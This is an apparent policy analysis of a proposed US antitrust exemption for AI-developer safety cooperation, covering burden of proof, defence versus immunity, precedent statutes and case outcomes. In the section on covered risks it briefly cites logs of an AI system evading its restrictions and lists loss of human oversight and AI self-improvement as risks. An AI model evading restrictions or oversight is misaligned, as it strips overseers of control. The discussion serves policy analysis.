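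In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer has to prove an exemption from overtime law only by a preponderance of the evidence. Sales representatives had sued a food distributor for overtime pay, and the company replied that they were exempt as "outside salesmen". It lost at trial because it had not proved this by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard. Courts require more than a preponderance only when a statute or the Constitution does, or in rare cases such as a government attempt to take away someone's citizenship.

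The sales representatives had argued for the higher standard partly because employers control most of the evidence. The Court answered that the same is true in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. Plaintiffs suing AI firms could similarly argue that the firms control their internal messages, but courts would probably reject that argument for the same reason.

The firms also have to convince the judge that the exemption's wording covers what they did. In *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), the Supreme Court said it was "well settled" that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and it refused to extend an exemption for the business of insurance to an insurer's agreements with pharmacies. In employment law, however, the Court rejected a narrow reading of overtime exemptions in 2018 in favour of a "fair reading", according to Mondaq. AI firms could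 ask for the same treatment, but the 2018 case was not about antitrust and left *Royal Drug* in place. Their lawyers should assume that a doubtful case, such as a threat report that also gives a model's launch date, will fall outside the exemption.

### What an express clause adds

A clause calling a safety exemption an affirmative defence changes little if courts would treat the exemption as one anyway. In *Morton Salt*, a clause in the statute expressly put the burden on the seller, but the Court relied first on the general rule and only then on the clause. The point was easy there, since Morton had conceded that the FTC did not bear the burden. In *Meacham*, the parties did dispute the burden, and the Court reached the same result from the general rule and the structure of the statute.

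If Congress expressly called a statutory exemption an affirmative defence, defendants could not argue that plaintiffs must disprove it. Knolls claimed that its exemption merely explained what counted as age discrimination, which would have left the employees to prove that the company's reasons were unreasonable. Without such a label, AI firms might similarly claim that genuine safety cooperation is not a restraint of trade, so plaintiffs must disprove the safety purpose.

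A clause can also set the standard of proof. This has some value, because the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit required clear and convincing evidence from employers until the Supreme Court corrected it in *E.M.D. Sales*. The U.S. Senate bill specifies a preponderance of the evidence, so courts could not require a higher standard.

Careless wording can create disputes over the burden of proof. The bill's burden clause mentions good faith and exclusive purpose but none of the exemption's other conditions, so a firm might argue that Congress left those for the plaintiff to disprove. The argument is weak, because the same subsection makes the whole exemption an affirmative defence and the general rule would fill any gap. Congress could still avoid the dispute by making the firm prove "every condition of the exemption".

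Congress would change much more if it reversed the general rule, keeping the exemption but requiring plaintiffs to allege and prove that the firms' conduct fell outside it. Subscribers would then need some facts about the firms' purpose before they had seen any internal documents, and many suits would fail at the start. This provision would be an exemption but not an affirmative defence.

### What makes a protection an immunity

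The Supreme Court distinguished a defence from an immunity in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (February 2026). Alejandro Menocal had been held at a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. He sued its operator, GEO Group, for making detainees clean the common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. GEO relied on a 1940 precedent that protects contractors who do what the government has authorised and directed. The trial judge found that the government had not told GEO to adopt these rules, and GEO tried to appeal before the trial.

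Whether GEO could appeal before trial depended on the kind of protection it had. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a party with a defence on the merits claims to have acted lawfully. An immunity is a right not to stand trial, and a party can invoke it without making that claim. An appeal after the trial would come too late to protect that right, so courts usually let a defendant appeal immediately when a judge denies it immunity. GEO's protection applied only to contractors that had acted lawfully, so it was a defence, and GEO had to wait until after the trial to appeal.

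By that test, an exemption like the one in the Schiff–Banks bill would be a defence even if Congress deleted the words "affirmative defense", because a firm that relies on it argues on the merits that its conduct was not a violation.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but called Kagan's test oversimplified. Qualified immunity, which shields officials from many damages suits, often depends on whether the official broke the law, yet courts treat it as an immunity. Alito would instead ask whether an early appeal is needed to protect an especially important public interest, such as the separation of powers or the work of government officials. AI firms could argue that preventing a catastrophe is at least as important. They would have trouble persuading him, since he refused an early appeal to a company doing the government's own work.

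Congress can settle this by statute rather than leave it to the courts. It can expressly bar a type of claim, whether or not the conduct was lawful, and give defendants a right to appeal immediately if a judge lets such a claim proceed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately in the GEO case to stress that Congress has authority over which rulings parties can appeal early.

### One lawsuit under three designs

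Take again the three developers with the thirty-day testing hold, whose subscribers sue them. Imagine the case under three different laws:

- **No statute:** only the existing antitrust laws apply.
- **Affirmative defence:** Congress has exempted joint tests that developers run in good faith and solely for safety, and the developers must prove that they did so.
- **Immunity:** Congress has barred antitrust suits over any testing agreement that the developers filed with the Justice Department in advance.

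Under the defence, the subscribers can file almost the same complaint as they could if there were no statute. Under the immunity, they would be wise to add facts that put the developers' conduct outside the filed agreement, for example that the developers secretly extended the hold to ninety days.

The developers then move to dismiss. At this stage the judge assumes that the subscribers' factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). If the subscribers infer a secret agreement from a few public statements, their complaint may fail this test under any of the three laws. But the developers can hardly deny an agreement if they openly announced the thirty-day hold, and the case will probably continue unless a statute stops it.

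The immunity can end the case here. The judge compares the complaint with the filed agreement and, if they match, dismisses the claim without asking why the developers wanted the hold. But if the subscribers plausibly allege a secret ninety-day hold, the judge must let that part of the case continue.

The defence rarely works so quickly, because it depends on facts that the complaint need not contain. But a judge can dismiss a case if the complaint itself proves the defence, as when the plaintiff gives dates showing that the time limit for suing has passed. The subscribers might likewise prove the defence in their own complaint if they quoted the whole agreement and described the hold as purely a safety measure.

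In *Cunningham*, the Supreme Court suggested other ways to end weak suits early. A judge can order the plaintiffs to reply to the defendant's answer with specific facts showing why an exemption does not apply. If they have none, the judge can decide the case on the pleadings alone. *Claims and Defenses* (2025), a post on a civil procedure blog, describes this sequence. Alito and two other justices encouraged trial judges to order such replies, though Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* calls the step uncommon.

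The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists three further tools from the opinion: limited discovery, sanctions for baseless claims, and fee shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Fee shifting would not help the developers, because antitrust law gives a successful defendant no right to recover its fees. Sanctions would help only if the exemption applied so clearly that no reasonable lawyer would have sued.

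These methods work best when a document can settle the question. If the defence required only that developers notify the Justice Department before a test, they could attach the notice to their answer and ask for judgment within months. A defence that requires a safety purpose would take much longer to prove, since a company can't prove its own motives with a single document. If Congress made an immunity conditional on purpose, the judge would likewise need evidence of motive before deciding whether it applied, and the developers would lose much of the protection from litigation that an immunity normally gives.

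If the case survives a motion to dismiss, it moves to discovery, often the most expensive stage, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. Defendants who expect to win may still settle to avoid this cost, which is why Alito wrote in *Cunningham* that "getting by a motion to dismiss is often the whole ball game" (quoted by the pensions consultancy October Three).

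A defence based on purpose can widen discovery. Without a statutory defence, the subscribers would mainly want evidence about the agreement and its effects on competition. Once the developers claim safety was their only purpose, the subscribers can also ask for board papers, launch plans and messages about what rivals were doing. If the developers say they acted in good faith because their lawyers approved the hold, they will ordinarily have to disclose that legal advice.

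After discovery, the developers can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. How easily they can win it depends on who has the burden of proof. If the subscribers must prove a fact, such as harm to competition, the developers can win by pointing out that the subscribers lack adequate evidence of it. But to win on their own defence, the developers need evidence of good faith and safety purpose so strong that a jury would have to accept it. One message from a sales director welcoming the delay of a rival's launch could send the defence to trial.

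Courts have also been wary of deciding questions of motive without a trial. In *Poller v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1962), the Supreme Court told judges to use summary judgment sparingly in complex antitrust cases where motive and intent are central. The Court has since become more willing to end weak antitrust cases at summary judgment, but its later decisions concern plaintiffs who lack evidence, so they are less useful to defendants who must prove their own purpose.

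At trial, the subscribers must first prove a violation, or the developers win without needing the defence. If the subscribers prove one, the developers can still escape liability by proving that their tests met every condition of the exemption, a defence they would not have without the statute.

Finally, the defence and the immunity differ in when the developers can appeal. If the judge wrongly rejects the defence before trial, the developers must normally wait until after the trial to appeal. They can ask for permission to appeal sooner, but both the trial judge and the appeals court have to agree. If the judge wrongly rejects the immunity, the developers can usually appeal immediately. That protects them from an unnecessary trial, but it can also delay subscribers with a good claim for a year or more.

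### The mushroom growers' defence

A dispute between mushroom growers and their customers shows how slowly a defence can work. In 2000, farmers and related businesses, mostly in the eastern United States, formed a co-operative that set minimum prices. It also bought mushroom farms and resold them on condition that nobody grew mushrooms there. The growers relied on the Capper–Volstead Act, which lets farmers market their produce together.

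The Justice Department concluded after an investigation that the group was a co-operative under the Act. According to Justia's *In Re* (2011) summary, the department settled in 2005 on terms that required the co-operative to cancel the restrictions on the farms. Private buyers soon sued over the same practices, and the department's view of the co-operative's status did not bind the judge in their case.

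The court in *In re Mushroom Direct Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (O'Neill, 2009) tried to resolve the Capper–Volstead exemption early. The first phase of discovery dealt with that question, and the parties then asked for summary judgment on it. This is a sensible way to limit the cost of a defence, because a win for the growers could have avoided a much longer case. But the growers lost because one member of the co-operative was not technically a grower.

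The growers asked the Third Circuit to review that ruling immediately. In 2011 the appeals court agreed that whether one ineligible member, perhaps included by mistake, could strip the whole co-operative of its protection was a "serious and unsettled" question. It still refused to decide the question, holding that the Act provides a defence to liability and does not entitle a co-operative "to avoid entirely the burden" of litigation, as the National Law Review reports. The growers did not get a trial judge's permission to appeal until October 2014, when the ruling was five years old, according to Gurrieri (2014), in *Mushroom Collective Gets OK For 3rd Circ. Antitrust Appeal*.

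The exemption was still in dispute in a related suit by the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie. At a hearing in November 2021, the judge asked whether the 2009 ruling applied to the co-operative's conduct after August 2005, and both sides filed new motions on the question. The resulting opinion, *Winn Dixie v. Eastern Mushroom* (2022), refers to "Capper-Volstead immunity" and, a few lines later, to a "limited exemption". Lawyers evidently use the words loosely even where the appeals court has held that the Act gives no immunity from suit.

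A defendant can lose its affirmative defence and still win if the plaintiff fails to prove the rest of the case. In the Winn-Dixie case, the growers never recovered their exemption, but the jury found against Winn-Dixie and the Third Circuit refused to order a new trial, according to the law firm Troutman.

Few antitrust cases last this long, so we can't infer the usual delay from the growers' experience. An immunity would have let them appeal in 2009, but it would not have solved every problem. If it had covered only true farmers' co-operatives, someone would still have had to find out what business that one member was in.

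### What each design might cost a firm

A hypothetical example can show how these differences affect a firm's decision to cooperate. In each suit, the plaintiffs claim a loss of $100 million, which the court would triple to $300 million if they won. If the suit survives the motion to dismiss, the firm spends $30 million on the rest of the litigation. The chance of surviving that motion is 60% with no statute or with a defence, and 20% under an immunity. In any suit that survives, the plaintiffs have a 30% chance of proving a violation. If they prove one and the firm has statutory protection, there is a 25% chance that the protection fails.

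The expected cost of a suit is the chance that it survives multiplied by the sum of the litigation cost and the expected damages. The table also includes a reform in which Congress leaves liability unchanged but limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss.

| Design | Calculation | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No statute | 0.6 × (30 + 0.3 × 300) | 72 |
| Only treble damages removed | 0.6 × (30 + 0.3 × 100) | 36 |
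| Affirmative defence | 0.6 × (30 + 0.3 × 0.25 × 300) | 31.5 |
| Immunity | 0.2 × (30 + 0.3 × 0.25 × 300) | 10.5 |

The defence cuts the expected cost by more than half, to 31.5, of which 18 is for litigation and 13.5 for damages. Even if the defence never failed, the firm would still have an expected cost of 18, because it would have to pay its lawyers to prove the defence.

This also explains why a firm with a good defence might settle. Once a suit has survived the motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs have only a 7.5 per cent chance of winning damages (0.3 × 0.25). But the firm's expected costs are 30 for litigation and 22.5 for damages, so on average it would save money by settling for less than 52.5.

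The result depends heavily on how likely the defence is to fail. If the chance of failure rises from 0.25 to 0.5, perhaps because firms struggle to prove that they had no commercial motive, the firm's expected cost with the defence rises to 45. The firm would then do better if Congress removed treble damages instead, which would leave it with an expected cost of 36. The two reforms cost the firm the same when the defence fails one time in three. A defence with strict conditions could be worth less to a cautious firm than a limit on damages, which it would get without proving anything about its motives.

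The figure of 10.5 for the immunity is probably too low. It assumes protection is no more likely to fail in suits that survive an immunity motion than in suits that survive with a defence. In practice, judges should dismiss the suits that the immunity clearly covers and keep those it may not cover. With the defence, 60 of every 100 suits survive the motion to dismiss, and the protection would fail in 15 of them. If those 15 are all among the 20 that survive under the immunity, the chance of failure in a surviving suit is 0.75. The expected cost of the immunity is then 0.2 × (30 + 0.3 × 0.75 × 300), or 19.5.

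On that assumption, the immunity saves the firm 12 compared with the defence, all from lower litigation costs. Expected damages stay at 13.5 because the same unprotected conduct still leads to liability. The original figure of 10.5 implies a further saving of 9, which the firm would get only if judges dismissed suits in which its protection would have failed at trial. Injured customers would lose that 9 in compensation.

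## How have earlier laws protecting cooperation between competitors worked?

Congress has often protected cooperation between competitors, but not in a standard way. It has exempted some conduct from antitrust law and limited the damages for other conduct. Sometimes it has required the government to approve an agreement first. Felstead suggests modelling an AI safety law on the existing protections for information-sharing and joint research. The table compares those two protections with three others.

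| Law | What it protects | Who must prove what | What plaintiffs can still sue over | What government does beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Exchanges of cyber threat information and defensive measures | No burden clause, so the general rule puts the burden on the defendant | Price-fixing, boycotts, exchanges of competitive plans, and sharing that breaks the act's rules | Nothing |
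| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1984, extended in 1993 and 2004) | Joint research, testing and production, and the work of standards bodies | The plaintiff must prove harm under the rule of reason | Any unreasonable restraint, but only for actual damages if the firms gave notice | Publishes the firms' notice without approving it |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (1950, present form 1991) | Voluntary agreements for national defence | The defendant must prove that it followed an approved agreement; the plaintiff can defeat the defence by proving an unlawful purpose | Conduct outside the agreement | The president starts the process, the Attorney General approves the agreement and officials supervise it |
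| Residency match law (2004) | The system that assigns new doctors to hospitals | Nobody has to prove a purpose, and plaintiffs cannot use the match as evidence | Agreements to fix doctors' pay | Nothing |
| Section 568 (1994 to 2022) | Some cooperation on financial aid between universities | The universities must prove that they ignore applicants' finances in admissions | Cooperation that fails the conditions, and agreements on an individual student's award | Nothing |

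### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest existing model for exchanging reports of AI threats. Its antitrust exemption lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. An indicator might describe a software vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The act does not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans, such as a product's release date.

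A separate clause in the U.S. Code provides that "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private entity for sharing or receiving threat information in accordance with the act, and it requires judges to dismiss such suits promptly. That protection is much closer to an immunity than the exemption is. Its most obvious use is against privacy claims, for instance from a customer whose details appeared in a shared file. The wording is broad enough to cover antitrust claims too, although a plaintiff could argue that Congress dealt with those in the exemption.

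To be covered by the clause, a company must still remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat before it shares a threat report. If a plaintiff plausibly alleges that the company skipped this step, the judge may need evidence before deciding whether the clause applies, so any dismissal may not be prompt.

Congress gave the act a ten-year life and has struggled to renew it. The act lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down. A spending bill revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until the president signed another extension on 3 February, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as retroactive to the original expiry date. A company that shared a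 threat report during the shutdown therefore got its protection back, but could not have counted on that when it decided to share.

In September 2026 Congress extended the act again, to 11 December. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a longer renewal. He chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants the law to address his concerns about free speech. Industry groups told House leaders that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse in which companies and agencies jointly find and patch vulnerabilities.

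The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk (2026) reports that 35 business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep this provision in the final bill. But the Senate had not begun debating the bill, and after the midterm elections The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. In mid-November, the act was still due to expire within a month. A temporary AI exemption could likewise leave developers with a working system for sharing threats but no assurance that the legal protection would last.

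### Joint research and lower damages

The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA) lets people sue over joint research but makes losing less expensive for the defendants. Congress passed the original version for research in 1984, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and standards bodies in 2004.

Courts must judge a joint venture that the NCRPA covers under the rule of reason rather than the per se rule, whether the plaintiff sues under federal antitrust law or a similar state law. Firms get this protection without filing anything. If they also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal fees.

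In the earlier example of four AI firms whose agreement cost customers $100 million, the one firm that did not settle owed $270 million. Under the NCRPA it would owe $70 million, plus interest and the customers' legal fees.

Under the NCRPA, the court must also award a successful defendant its legal fees if the plaintiff's claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This gives plaintiffs some reason to avoid very weak suits, but it does not help a firm that defeats a reasonable claim.

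Firms notify both agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, saying who is taking part and what the venture is for. One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a general description in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Neither agency approves the venture. The limit on damages applies only to suits filed after the notice takes effect, which gives firms a reason to notify early.

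The firms can also give notice without creating evidence against themselves, because the fact that they filed is admissible only to show that they qualify for the limit on damages. Amodei's request for a waiver had no such protection, and the *Buist* plaintiffs are using it against the AI companies.

Joint safety tests could fit within the NCRPA, which covers experiments, the systematic study of phenomena, and the exchange and analysis of research information. Developers could sign a written testing agreement and notify the agencies without waiting for Congress to act.

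The NCRPA would probably cover the tests in the earlier example, but it would not cover the thirty-day hold that the three developers agreed to. The act excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets, distributes or provides its own products, as well as most restrictions on a participant's other research. The developers could therefore still face the per se rule and treble damages over the hold. A joint promise to stop training new models would fall outside the act for the same reasons.

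The 2004 amendments protect an organisation that writes a common standard, but not the companies that take part in its work. If the standard violates antitrust law, a participating company that stands to benefit directly remains liable for treble damages. To qualify for protection, the organisation must also have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A group run by the largest AI developers could fail the balance requirement.

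### Agreements that the government approves first

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act began as a broad immunity. In 1950, during the Korean War, Congress protected anything a firm did at the president's request under a voluntary agreement. Within a year the government had approved 30 such agreements, including some with manufacturers of tanks and artillery shells, according to White & Case (2020).

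Congress replaced the immunity with a defence in 1975. Editorial notes in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* preserve the wording, which required a firm to show that it had acted in good faith, complied fully with section 708 and its regulations, and followed the terms of its agreement.

In 1991 Congress changed who must prove what under the defence. A firm no longer has to show good faith, but it must prove that it complied with the section and that its conduct fell within the approved agreement. The defence is available only if the government actively supervised that agreement. The plaintiff can still defeat the defence by showing that the firm acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

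If the evidence of motive was evenly balanced, a firm would probably have lost the defence under the 1975 version, because it had to prove good faith. Under the present version, it keeps the defence unless the plaintiff can prove the unlawful purpose.

An emergency natural-gas law divides the burden of proof differently. The U.S. Code gives gas companies a defence if they acted "solely for the purpose of complying" with a presidential order or request, and did not act to injure competition. The company must prove that compliance was its sole purpose, which is difficult for a business, while its opponent must prove that it acted to injure competition. If the evidence about compliance were evenly balanced, the company could lose its defence even though nobody had proved that it wanted to injure competition.

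The FTC calls section 708 of the Defense Production Act a "limited antitrust exemption", while the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) calls it a "special defense". The text of the law supports the second description. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act gives anyone an antitrust immunity or defence except as section 708 specifically allows, and that section allows a defence.

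Section 708 differs from the NCRPA most in the control it gives the government before and during an agreement. The president must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials and companies then draft an agreement. It can take effect only if the Attorney General, after consulting the head of the FTC, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose. The head of the antitrust division now makes this finding, according to a Federal Register notice. An agreement lasts up to five years before it needs renewal, and the Attorney General must report on it annually to Congress and the president.

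The second Trump administration has used section 708 twice, according to a primer on Mondaq. One agreement lets nuclear-fuel companies coordinate investment in capacity, from mining uranium to recycling spent fuel. On 11 June 2026 the president authorised agreements that could let munitions manufacturers share information about their supply chains and plan together for shortages. The primer warns companies not to rely on section 708 to coordinate until the government has approved an agreement that covers them.

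Both projects are meant to increase production, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would restrict it. Section 708 does not expressly rule out such an agreement, but the president would have to accept that it served national defence. The section also protects companies while they develop an agreement that the president has initiated, which is close to the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei requested. However, meetings to develop these agreements are normally public, and AI companies cannot start the process themselves.

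Nobody knows how well the defence would hold up in court, because there are no published decisions on the protection that section 708 gives. Government approval may discourage people from suing, or there may have been too few agreements to produce many disputes.

### Two exemptions in court

Courts have tested two narrower exemptions, with very different results. The first concerned the match that places new American doctors in hospital training posts. Students and hospitals rank each other, and a computer program assigns each student to one hospital. In 2002, a group of young doctors sued the Association of American Medical Colleges, a number of hospitals and the organisation that runs the match. They claimed that the match helped keep their pay down, because a student with one assigned job cannot bargain between offers. In February 2004, the trial judge in *Jung v. Association of American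 Medical Colleges* allowed the main claim to proceed.

Two months later, Congress intervened through a section of an unrelated pensions law, which provided that sponsoring, running or joining a residency match was not unlawful under the antitrust laws. The section also barred federal courts from admitting evidence of that conduct to support an antitrust claim, and both rules applied to pending cases. The judge dismissed the lawsuit in August 2004, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2006.

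The law did not protect agreements between hospitals to fix residents' pay. The doctors argued that their case could therefore continue, but the judge disagreed because the match was integral to the conspiracy they had alleged. It is uncertain whether the doctors had lost any money. The economists Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth compared medical fellowships with and without a match and found no difference in pay. Roth had helped to redesign the match, so the doctors' lawyers would probably have challenged that finding at a trial.

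The second exemption concerned financial aid. From 1958, the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed on aid terms and met each year to decide how much the families of students admitted to more than one of them should pay. The Justice Department sued in 1991 (Legal Newsline, *Elite private colleges can’t cap off price-fixing collusion class action*), and the case led to a consent decree that restricted this cooperation.

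In 1994 Congress passed section 568, a temporary exemption that let universities use common principles to assess students' financial need. It applied only to universities that admitted all their students "need-blind", meaning without considering whether the students could pay. A group of universities began working together under the exemption in 1998.

Students sued 17 of these universities in January 2022. They claimed that the common method had reduced their aid, and that the exemption did not apply because some of the universities favoured applicants from wealthy families. Judge Matthew Kennelly refused to dismiss the case that August. The students did not yet have to prove their claims about admissions, and the universities could not establish the exemption from the complaint alone. Congress let section 568 expire the following month.

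Twelve universities have since settled for a total of about $319 million, an average of roughly $27 million each, according to Legal Newsline's *Lawyers’ ‘misleading statements’ hang cloud over college finaid class action*. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Payments Go Out in Financial Aid Price-Fixing Suit* (2026) reported that students and alumni began receiving payments in August 2026. The settlements do not prove that the universities broke the law or would have lost the exemption at trial, because a defendant that expects to win may still have good reason to settle.

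Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and Penn are still fighting the case. In January 2026, Kennelly denied them summary judgment but agreed with them that the claims required a full rule-of-reason analysis. By then the dispute was mainly about whether the universities had made an agreement and whether it had raised prices. The judge noted that even a mutual understanding to exchange information can violate the Sherman Act if it harms competition, which is a useful warning to AI firms.

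On 1 June he certified a class of more than 224,000 current and former students (Weiss and Peterson, 2026, *Why A Class Was Certified In Financial Aid Info-Sharing Case*). Later that month he ruled that the universities had to wait for a jury verdict before appealing the order that sent them to trial (Wood, 2026, *Elite Schools Must Face Aid-Fixing Trial First, Appeal Later*). Defendants without an immunity usually have to wait until after trial to appeal such an order.

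The five universities did get an early appeal on a different question, the certification of the class, which an appeals court agreed to review on 24 August (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Cornell, Four Other Universities May Appeal Class Certification*, 2026). The trial had to wait for that review (Wood, *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*, 2026). More than four and a half years after the students sued, the universities had not won the case, and it had not reached a jury.

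The residency law worked quickly because the judge could apply it without settling a disputed fact. Everyone agreed that the hospitals took part in the match, and the law made their reasons irrelevant. Protection under section 568 depended on how each university had treated its applicants, and the evidence for that was in admissions files and internal messages. The wording of the exemptions does not explain the difference, since both laws provided that certain conduct was "not unlawful" under the antitrust laws.

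An AI exemption that depends on a safety purpose would have the same weakness as section 568. To end *Buist* as quickly as Congress ended the doctors' case, a law would have to apply to pending suits and cover the companies' conduct regardless of motive. Such a law would defeat the subscribers' claims even if the companies had used safety as an excuse to avoid competing, just as the doctors lost without a trial on whether the match had lowered their pay.

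### Did protection lead to more cooperation?

The case for protecting cooperation depends partly on whether protection leads firms to cooperate more. The evidence on this is weak because it consists mostly of counts of joint ventures or shared files, with no good estimate of what firms would have done without the law.

The National Science Board counted more than 800 joint ventures registered under the NCRPA by the end of 2001, which shows that many firms thought the protection was worth a short filing. But the total must include ventures that firms would have formed anyway, and it leaves out those that never registered. New registrations peaked in the mid-1990s and then fell sharply while the legal protection stayed the same, so changes in business conditions or research funding may have mattered more than antitrust law.

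The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system through which companies and agencies exchange cyber threat indicators. In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The 2015 act was in force throughout that period, but an important contributor had stopped supplying data because of security concerns about moving it into the government's system, and the department had no adequate plan for recruiting and keeping contributors.

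An AI threat exchange could fail in the same way if its members didn't trust the technology or had too little reason to contribute. But the inspector general's figures don't show that the 2015 act failed, because they cover only the government's system, and companies also exchange threat information directly and through industry groups. The law firm Wiley Rein claims that organisations have increased their sharing over the past decade, often in reliance on the act. This may be true, but the firm gives no count, and attacks also became more frequent and more serious, which gave companies other reasons to share.

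The lapse in autumn 2025 was a rough test of whether companies shared information only because the act protected them. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the lapse appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, but gives no figures. This is some evidence against the strongest claims for the act. However, the lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law, so they might behave differently if the protection ended for good.

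The government approved 30 agreements in the first year of the Defense Production Act, which is perhaps the best evidence that a broad immunity encourages cooperation. But the United States was at war, and the government was asking manufacturers to work together on weapons that it intended to buy. AI firms that agreed to delay a model would have no such customer.

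## What does the Schiff–Banks bill protect, and what must a firm prove?

The Schiff–Banks bill would let AI developers exchange information or assistance about certain grave dangers, and agree to delay or limit AI systems to reduce those dangers. A developer facing an antitrust suit over such cooperation would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for an "exclusive purpose". The purpose requirement is harder to meet, because a company that protects its models from foreign theft also protects its income.

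### The six covered risks

The bill applies only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which means the potential for AI to lead to any of six outcomes. In the U.S. Senate text they are, in short:

- theft, distillation, weaponisation, training, development or deployment of AI by a "covered nation", or by an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security;
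- substantial help with developing or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, or loss of control over it, that is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety;
- a substantial reduction in the ability of developers, users, auditors or government bodies to oversee, restrict or shut down an AI system for which they are responsible;
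- AI that improves itself, or substantially helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above, or that benefits a covered nation or an entity it owns, controls or directs.

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Its authors are affiliated with the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill and gave its sponsors input on it.

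The list omits many familiar complaints about AI, including fraud, discrimination, false information and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Developers who jointly wrote rules for conversations with suicidal teenagers would therefore have to rely on existing antitrust law.

The word "potential" sets no minimum probability. A plaintiff would probably argue that a remote possibility doesn't count. The developer could answer that Congress required a "substantial risk" in some entries and left those words out of others.

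To prove a weapons risk, a developer could present tests in which people with and without access to the model attempt the same dangerous task. To prove a loss of oversight, it could use logs of an AI system evading its restrictions, such as those from the attack on Hugging Face. For distillation, it would rely on account records. Senator Schiff's one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

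Records like these would easily prove unauthorised access, which the bill defines to include systematic querying designed to copy a model's capabilities. A link to the Chinese state could be harder to prove, because the bill requires that a covered nation own, control or direct the entity, and several leading Chinese AI labs are private companies. But a developer would not need to prove that link if it proved that the copying creates a substantial risk of one of the other outcomes, such as the copy helping someone to build a biological weapon. Just Security notes that a model's built-in safeguards do not reliably carry over into a distilled copy.

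### Exchanging information or assistance

Section 3(a)(1) protects two or more "non-Federal entities" that exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. The term "non-Federal entity" comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, where it includes companies, other private organisations, and state and local governments. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so one developer could lend another engineers or computing power, or let the other test an unreleased model.

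In the earlier example of three developers with a thirty-day testing hold, the tests fall under section 3(a)(1), and the developers could begin them without telling the government. Schiff's summary says that companies must give the Justice Department written notice "before any coordinated action", but the bill itself requires notice only before a delay or limitation.

The sponsors' main example is developers sharing information about distillation. A foreign lab can spread its queries across several American developers, so each sees only part of the campaign. Just Security cites a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which lists account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts as data the developers could usefully compare. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two firms can discover that they received the same prompt without showing each other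 the text.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that its members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. He speaks for companies that would benefit from the bill, but he named a specific discussion they had avoided, which makes his testimony better evidence than a general complaint about legal uncertainty. His testimony is consistent with the April report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating against distillation, if they shared only ways of detecting it.

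The sponsors want the bill to cover exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum and through federal bodies such as the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The bill names none of these bodies, but it would presumably still protect two developers that sent each other reports through one of them, because the exchange would still be between two non-Federal entities.

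### Agreeing on a delay

Section 3(a)(2) protects firms that "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce covered risks by delaying or limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. The firms must first send written notice to the Justice Department's Assistant Attorney General for the Antitrust Division. The thirty-day hold would need this notice, but the tests would not.

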